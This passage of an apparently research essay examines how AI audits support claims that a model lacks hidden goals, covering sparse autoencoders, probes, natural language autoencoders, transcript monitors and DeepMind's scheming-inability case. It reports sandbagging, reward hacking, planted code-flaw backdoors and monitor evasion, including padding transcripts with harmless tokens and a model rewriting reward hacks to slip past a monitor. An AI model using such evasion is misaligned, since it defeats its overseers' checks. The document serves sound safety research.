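The other role concerns tests that the model may recognise as tests. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and repeated its behavioural evaluations. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and assist misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the model isn't hiding worse behaviour until it believes a situation is real. But it says it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal such behaviour, so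 the method's sensitivity is unknown.

The conclusion depends mainly on behavioural evidence, which is hard to interpret for the same reason as a latent that doesn't activate. Anthropic found no sign that the model pursues misaligned goals consistently across situations. It lists three possible explanations: the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, it has some and hid them, or it has some and the tests didn't bring them out.

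Anthropic cites tests of the model's ability to keep secrets as evidence that it didn't hide anything. In one test, researchers told the model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. When the model reasoned at length, it succeeded undetected in only about 4% of attempts. But a model with hidden goals might deliberately do badly on such a test, and Anthropic can't rule this out. The claim that the model has no hidden goals therefore rests partly on the claim that it couldn't hide them, which assumes that it wasn't sandbagging.

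For tendencies that the tests didn't bring out, Anthropic relies mainly on monitored use of the model by its own staff. This use includes realistic opportunities for harm, but fewer strange or extreme situations than a deliberate test. In a recent exercise, researchers trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit didn't detect this tendency because it never created those conditions. An SAE would probably not have revealed it either, for the same reason. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did catch the harmful behaviour itself.

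That monitoring comes with the kind of figures an absence claim needs. Another Claude model reads what the agent did, including its written reasoning, and flags suspicious transcripts. Anthropic measured how often this monitor flags transcripts that contain dangerous behaviour. It also flags about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, which gives a rough false-alarm rate. The last column of the table applies these rates to a transcript with a 10% prior probability of being dangerous, chosen to allow comparison with earlier examples.

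| Dangerous transcripts | Share flagged | Probability of danger if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hard benchmark | 87% | 1.4% |
| Same, after 200,000 harmless tokens | 63% | 4.0% |
| Same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% | 7.1% |
| Best attack strategy found by a human tester | about 0% | 10.1% |

Anthropic notes that the third row is less like its real set-up, where the monitor runs many times during a long transcript. The tester in the last row came from METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. Against that tester's best strategy, the absence of a flag is no evidence of safety. Anthropic argues that Claude Mythos Preview has no information about these weaknesses and gets no feedback that would let it learn them. The reassurance depends on this explicit assumption about the adversary.

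Anthropic ran a similar test on the monitor it uses during training. The monitor caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. When Claude Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of hacks that the monitor had reliably caught, it never brought a hack below the level that Anthropic treats as a severe issue in a single attempt. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded for about 40% of them. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because Anthropic does not train models against the monitor. It treats its main monitors and audits like a held-out test set and develops fixes on separate data.

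A developer could in principle publish the same figures for SAE latents. Risk reports may contain little about them partly for practical reasons. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes how Anthropic had earlier drafted detailed cases for hypothetical future models. Writing one for a real model forced the team to establish exactly what interpretability evidence it had or would soon have, which changed the team's focus considerably.

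Developers may not be able to rely on models' written reasoning for much longer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings increase the need for monitors that read activations. Anthropic already runs some in production, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

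His team also uses interpretability to investigate known incidents, such as cases in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The behaviour is already established, and researchers want to know what the model was representing when it acted. A latent that fires can provide a lead, and the investigation depends little on latents that do not fire.

### DeepMind's scheming-inability case

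The same difficulty arises in a safety case that relies on behavioural tests. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that conflict with its developers' intentions. Barrett and colleagues summarise the argument, which has this form:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need stealth at the level of the best humans and also basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as who is overseeing it).
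- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The evidence for the second step is that the model did badly on tests of both abilities. Six reviewers examined the case over three months, each working about one day a week. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for being open about some of its possible defeaters, but found important gaps.

Some of these concern the first step. The reviewers point out that a single bad change can cause enormous damage without any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million. Because these were accidents, they don't show that a scheming model could succeed without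 stealth, but they do undermine DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight of humans is enough to prevent severe harm.

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the original. In one, they argue that DeepMind relied too heavily on human oversight, and in another, that testing a product is never enough without checks on the organisation that makes it. In the remaining counter-case, they challenge the use of test results to show that an ability is absent. They argue that DeepMind offers no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, that the tests of situational awareness are narrow, that the stealth tests are less independent than their number suggests, and that DeepMind doesn't specify what tools or accumulated context the deployed system would have.

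A low score, like a latent at zero, looks the same whether the ability is missing or suppressed. A high score is much easier to interpret, because a model that passes a demanding test of stealth must have some ability to be stealthy. Behavioural tests therefore have the same asymmetry as SAE audits, and in this case DeepMind needed a low score, which is the weaker evidence.

Requiring two abilities also gives the argument less protection than it seems to if the model might sandbag. If each set of tests independently has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing the model, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If there is also a 5% chance that the model recognises the tests and deliberately fails all of them, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 6%, mostly because of this shared cause.

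The reviewers considered the results moderate evidence that the model lacks the abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak evidence that it lacks them in deployment. They chose not to publish likelihood ratios, because the inputs would be highly subjective and the tests overlap. They argue that behavioural tests alone can't justify such a high-stakes decision when the model's workings are unknown.

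The demand for proof that the model wasn't sandbagging goes too far if taken literally, since no experiment could provide it. A developer could instead report how often its methods detect sandbagging in models that researchers have trained to sandbag. Examining the model's internals might help, but the results of the sandbagging game give little reason to expect that current SAEs would settle whether the model was sandbagging.

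### Wording a negative claim

A developer can make a defensible negative claim by stating what it tested and how well the test works. It should limit the claim to a specific model version, use and property. It should identify the dictionary, layer and latents, and disclose whether they influenced the model's training. It should also describe the inputs and how the auditors chose them, and report the measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate of the whole procedure, including any filters and human review. It should state which adversaries the auditors tested against and which they did not.

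With invented figures, such a claim might read:

> This claim is about whether Model M, version 2, conceals an objective from its developer when it works as a coding agent with its standard tools. It no longer applies if the model or the tools change. The auditors monitored 40 latents at one layer, two thirds of the way through the model. The latents came from a dictionary of 1 million that the auditors trained after the model was finished, on text that included coding sessions. No one used these latents, or problems they revealed, to adjust the model's training. The auditors sampled 3,000 sessions at random from one month of internal use, and no latent raised an alarm that they upheld on review. They also applied the same procedure, without knowing which models were which, to 60 models trained to conceal different objectives and 60 models with no planted objective. It raised an alarm for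 45 of the first group (75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 84%) and 3 of the second (5%). The auditors make no claim about inputs chosen to keep the latents from activating, models trained to keep them from activating, or objectives that become active only under conditions absent from the sampled sessions, because they did not test these cases.

The negative result divides the odds of a concealed objective by about 3.8, which lowers a 10% probability to 2.8%. If the true sensitivity is at the bottom of the interval, the probability falls only to about 4.2%. Both figures assume that a real concealed objective would be as easy to detect as the planted ones. A reader who thinks someone trained the model to silence these latents should keep their estimate close to 10%.

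## What would make an absence claim stronger

That invented claim excluded cases the auditors hadn't tested, such as inputs chosen to keep the latents from activating. Researchers have proposed several ways to narrow such exclusions. Some make the audit more sensitive, others add a method that misses different cases, and others only measure how often the audit misses.

### Positive controls

A laboratory runs a positive control by testing a sample that it knows contains the substance. If the result is negative, the lab can't trust its other negative results. The simplest positive control for a latent is text about the concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* provides a script that runs such checks on published SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma. The user writes some prompts that contain a concept and some that don't, and the script records the SAE's response at the last token. The aim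 is to count the latents that correlate well with their labels but never fire when the concept is present.

Text that describes deception is a poor control for a model that lies, so the auditor also needs models that researchers have trained to show the behaviour. Adding the concept directly to the activations takes less work. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with 58 concepts, though they were testing natural language autoencoders rather than sparse autoencoders. They computed each concept's direction from contrasting texts and added it to the activations of Qwen3-8B at several strengths.

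The same procedure gives a detection limit for an SAE latent. Adding α times a direction v at the layer the SAE reads raises the latent's score by α(w·v), where w is the latent's row of the encoder matrix. If the score starts at 0.5, the threshold is 3.5 and w·v is 0.6, the latent fires only when α exceeds 5, so it will miss any weaker use of the concept from the same starting score. The direction should come from texts that weren't used to choose the latent, or the test will be too easy.

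An auditor can test how well the audit handles altered inputs by altering their own controls with a search like the one Li and colleagues used, then counting how many still raise an alarm. Suppose an audit with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 54 of 60 ordinary controls but only 6 of 60 altered ones. If the audit raises no alarm, a 10% prior probability of presence falls to 1.2% if nobody has tampered with the input, but only to 9.5% if somebody has. The auditor should report both figures. The second could still be too low, because a stronger search might suppress the alarms on the remaining six controls.

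Controls measure the weakness of an absence claim but don't reduce it unless the auditor uses the results to pick better latents or layers. An auditor who does this needs fresh controls to measure the improved audit, because the original controls will overstate how well it works.

### A second reader

A linear probe can read the same activations without using the dictionary. In Li and colleagues' experiments, probes usually still detected a text's topic after a one-token change had stopped the latents from activating, but those changes were not chosen to fool the probes.

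How much a second reader adds depends on whether it misses the same cases. If the two readers miss with probabilities m₁ and m₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the SAE misses 40% of cases and the probe misses 30%, with no false alarms. If the SAE alone is used and detects nothing, a 10% probability of presence falls to 4.3%. If both are used and their misses are independent, both miss 12% of cases, and detecting nothing lowers the probability to 1.3%. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, both miss 23% of cases and the probability falls only to 2.5%. The auditor can estimate ρ by running both methods on the same positive controls.

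A probe that reads more of the model's activations than the SAE does should miss fewer of the things the SAE misses. The strongest probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on their large set of falsehoods read every token of the last exchange at six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. On models with planted goals, their probes separated transcripts about the model's true goal from those about other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. An auditor could therefore question a model about a long list of possible goals and compare the probe's scores, but this would identify the true goal only if it were on the list.

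Both readers will still fail together if the model isn't using its secret on the chosen prompts. A probe can also stop working if the model is trained further. Dingeto (2026; *Train the Model, Not the Reader*) found that probes fell to nearly chance performance within 1,500 steps, although the information was still in the activations. A linear correction, fitted on activations from before and after the training, restored the probes in all nine cases tested. An auditor who trained a probe on an early version of a model should therefore run the positive controls again on the final version.

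Dingeto proposes changing the model. During training, simple classifiers read chosen content from the model's activations, and training penalizes the model when they fail. With 64 chosen words in Pythia-160M, this raised the AUC of a newly trained probe from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99 and made the model very slightly worse at predicting text. The method raises sensitivity directly, but the developer has to name the content in advance and label examples of it, which is easy for words but hard for hidden aims.

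### What the SAE leaves out

The auditor can also examine the residual, e = h − ĥ, which is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the residual in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map from the activation predicted 15–72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the SAE, which would be impossible if the residual were just noise. This suggests that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large regions of activation space.

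They also found that larger SAEs mostly struggle on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a second, larger dictionary of the same kind is a poor check on the first. Training on more relevant text may help more. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller residual with less linear structure than general-purpose SAEs did.

An auditor can check an absence claim by training the same probe three times, on the activations h, the latents z and the residual e. If the probe detects the concept in h and e but not in z, the dictionary has dropped the concept, and inactive latents are not evidence that the concept is absent. The auditor can also mark tokens with an unusually large residual as inconclusive instead of free of the concept.

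A dictionary can be incomplete even when the residual is small. If a concept contributes a component of length 2, perpendicular to the rest, to an activation vector of length 100, it accounts for 0.04% of the squared length, so an SAE could reconstruct 99.9% of the squared length and still omit the concept. Auditors also need to define the figure they report, since *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "dark matter" for several different quantities.

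### Training on masked text

A dictionary with fewer gaps would make an audit more sensitive. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) try to reduce absorption, which they trace to specific and general concepts appearing together in the training text. To break up these pairings, they give each token a 30% chance of being replaced with "..." before the language model processes the text, then train the SAE on the resulting activations.

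The table shows their absorption scores for SAEs with 4,096 latents. A higher score means less absorption.

| Active latents per token | Pythia-160M, ordinary | Pythia-160M, masked | Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | Gemma-2-2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most in the sparsest dictionaries and slightly hurt the two least sparse Gemma dictionaries. Letting more latents fire had a larger effect than masking. An ordinary Pythia dictionary with 40 active latents beats a masked one with 20, although a less sparse dictionary tends to produce more false alarms.

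The researchers also trained probes on the latents and tested them on eight datasets that differed from the training data. Masking raised the average AUC by 1.48 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma, but probes on the raw activations still did better. Masking therefore improves sensitivity modestly, but an auditor who can train a probe has a better option in using the raw activations.

### Dictionaries that come out the same twice

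In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) address the problem that two training runs produce different dictionaries. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and almost the same latent values on every input, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

A stable dictionary isn't enough to support an absence claim, because two encoders can provably share a dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents. For example, suppose latents 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1, and latent 3 has the direction (d₁ + d₂)/√2. One encoder can represent the activation d₁ + d₂ by setting latents 1 and 2 to 1, while another sets latent 3 alone to √2. An auditor watching latent 1 would see it fire under the first encoder but not under the second.

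Nelson and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition on the dictionary matrix D:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

This means the latents in z must be close to perpendicular. In the example, z = (1, 1, −√2) gives Dz = 0 although ‖z‖² is 4, so the condition fails for any δ below 1. Checking every combination of latents in a large dictionary would be impossible, so they check only combinations that occur in practice, by pooling the latents active on any two inputs. They prove that this is enough to make the latent values nearly identifiable under certain assumptions about the data.

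Two new SAE designs were more stable than a standard TopK SAE and reconstructed activations more accurately. One of the changes lets latents take negative values, so that a single latent can replace two with opposite directions. An auditor would then have to check a latent's sign as well as whether its value is zero.

Stability makes a failure to find a concept reproducible, but the dictionary may omit the same concept every time. Stability can even make misses more correlated, because retraining an unstable design gives the auditor a partly independent second check, while a perfectly stable design would miss the same concepts again. Nelson and colleagues describe stability as a prerequisite for recovering true concepts, not as proof of having recovered them.

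### Reducing blind spots

Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, starts from pairs of sentences with a small but important difference, such as "3 doses" and "8 doses". If the latents barely change between the two, the SAE has a blind spot. For pair i, the response is

D_i = ‖z_i′ − z_i‖ / ‖z_i‖

where z_i and z_i′ are the latent values for the two sentences. Balogh groups the pairs into families, such as negation or number swaps, and adds a training penalty for unequal responses within a family. The penalty is the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. It is zero when all the responses are equal, even if they are all tiny, so Balogh also tracks the size of the weakest responses.

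The test used 600 pairs from 16 families. The weakest-response range was defined to contain 20% of the pairs for an ordinary SAE. With the penalty, that share fell to 0% for GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 and to 5.5% for Gemma 2. The weakest responses also became stronger in 72 families not used in training, so the benefit extends beyond the listed changes.

A larger response helps an auditor only if it makes the right information easier to read. In Qwen, a probe for negation in new sentences reached an AUROC of 1.00 from the activations, 0.85 from the ordinary latents and 0.91 from the new ones, so the method recovered less than half of what the SAE had lost. The new Gemma latents did worse than the ordinary ones on the hardest cases of left–right differences in chest X-ray reports.

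The training families also included typing errors and synonyms, which an auditor would want a latent to ignore. Gemma's average response to typing errors more than tripled. Balogh checked whether meaningful changes still stood out from changes that preserve meaning. The separation improved by 0.037 AUROC for Gemma and 0.048 for Qwen, but didn't clearly change for GPT-2. Nobody has tested whether a dictionary trained this way is easier or harder to silence with a chosen token. The method acts on the latents as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular latent will fire.

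### What a certificate bounds

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a mathematical certificate that an SAE is faithful to its model. They replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how well the altered model predicts text. The central inequality is

R(M) ≤ R(P) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the original model's expected prediction loss, measured in bits. R(P) is the loss of a version that runs through the SAE and uses only latents that were active on a calibration text. ε is the average change in loss from the reconstruction, η is the probability that a new input needs a latent outside that set, and Δ is the largest possible change in loss. Each term is estimated on new text, with a margin added for sampling error.

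The certificate is informative if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing every token at random, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. With an SAE at layer 30, near the end of the model, the bound was 7.9 bits, compared with a measured loss of 5.3. At layers 4 to 16, no amount of data would bring the bound below the loss from random guessing. Early and middle layers are therefore the hardest to certify in this model, and auditors often read the middle ones.

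Even with a successful certificate, the altered model can differ greatly from the original. At layer 30, their most likely next tokens matched only 67% of the time. The larger problem for an absence claim is that the bound applies to an average. Suppose a concept matters on one token in a million, and dropping it raises the loss by the maximum of about 17 bits each time. The average loss rises by 0.000017 bits, far too little to affect the certificate.

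Conversely, an SAE could preserve a concept perfectly by spreading it over many latents with unrelated labels, and the auditor would see nothing on the watch list. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the test data, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen deliberately to silence a latent. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive behaviour and make no claim about what individual latents mean.

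To certify an absence claim, an auditor would have to bound the probability that the audit misses the concept when it is present. This requires labelled examples of the concept to use as positive controls. If the audit misses none of 60 independent controls, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate, but only for cases like the controls.

### Reading activations as sentences

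Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, have no fixed list of latents. One language model, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector and writes a short explanation of it. A second model, the reconstructor, estimates the vector from that explanation alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the estimate is close to the original. This objective doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude. The finished NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

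In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The NLAs' explanations mentioned the foreign language long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looked for signs that the model privately suspected it was being tested. It counted a transcript if any of the explanations at 50 random tokens mentioned being evaluated. The rates were 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

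NLAs also invent details. One explanation of a rhyme about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims were also more reliable when they recurred at several tokens.

A good reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system by Chalnev whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

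Dingeto changed one claim at a time in explanations from a public NLA and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. That is a lower bound, because the test often missed topics that the activation did encode. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that explanations gained unsupported details during training even as they became more useful, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a roughly constant rate of false claims.

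### Is an NLA's silence easier to interpret?

Invented details mainly threaten presence claims, which an auditor can check with other methods. For absence claims, the concern is what the explanations omit. Anthropic's blackmail test provides an accidental positive control, because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, so the auditors knew the suspicion was there. Suspicion appeared in the NLA explanations for fewer transcripts than in the model's own writing. One reason is that the 50 tokens sampled are a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. But the explanations did not mention the suspicion even right beside the place where the model wrote it.

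Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why an NLA may omit something. The information may not be in the activations. It may be there but contribute too little to the reconstruction to earn a reward. Or the NLA may not yet have learned to report it. Only the first would support an absence claim, and the NLA's explanation looks the same in all three cases. In one of Dingeto's artificial settings, probes could decode certain facts 55–72% of the time, but the verbaliser stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time.

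The choice of layer matters too. Bazzani and Mossing tested models that were keeping a secret word. For six of the words, their NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one it was trained on. A version that reads 28 layers at once did better on these models. They also added a short training stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but the NLA became less likely to report concepts that the researchers had injected, so this training helps with presence claims but weakens absence claims.

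A concept's absence from an NLA's output is in some ways harder to interpret than a latent that doesn't fire. An auditor can look up the latent's score and see how far it was from the threshold. An NLA always writes a fluent paragraph about something, with no score for what it left out. NLAs also take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, so the auditor has to sample tokens.

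Other methods help because they miss different things than sparse autoencoders do. Anthropic reports that in the auditing game with the reward-model objective, agents with NLAs and no access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of runs, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. An NLA is therefore a useful second check, but agents using one still usually fail. If an audit with 15% sensitivity and no false alarms found nothing, a 10% probability that the objective is present would fall only to 8.6%.

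### Concealment nobody anticipated

A sceptic can object that all these remedies cover only the forms of concealment that someone has thought of. Auditors plant objectives they can imagine, train probes on known kinds of lie and write sentence pairs for distinctions they already consider important. With NLAs, auditors don't have to specify in advance what to look for, but they still have to choose the prompts and tokens and recognise what matters in the output.

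Balogh's method improved responses in families it had not trained on. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mostly on lies that contradict the conversation, but the probes also caught lies about hidden goals. Researchers devised those new cases too, so we can't tell from these results how a method would perform on a strategy nobody has thought of.

An absence claim with stated limits can still change a decision. Suppose using a model brings a benefit of 1 if it is harmless and a loss of 20 if it has a hidden objective. Using it is worthwhile when the probability of a hidden objective is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. An auditor starts at 10% and thinks that 70% of possible hidden objectives resemble the positive controls. The audit catches 90% of those and none of the others, so its overall sensitivity is 0.63. If the false-alarm rate is 5% and the audit finds nothing, the probability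 falls to 4.1%, which is below the threshold, so the developer should use the model.

If only half of the possible objectives resemble the controls, the probability falls only to 6.0%, and the developer should not go ahead. No experiment measures that share, so the auditor must state it as a judgement. The share also limits how far better tools can lower the probability. If 30% of possible objectives are unlike anything the auditors tested, even perfect detection of the rest leaves the probability at 3.4%. That is low enough for this decision, but not for one in which the possible loss is 100 times the benefit.
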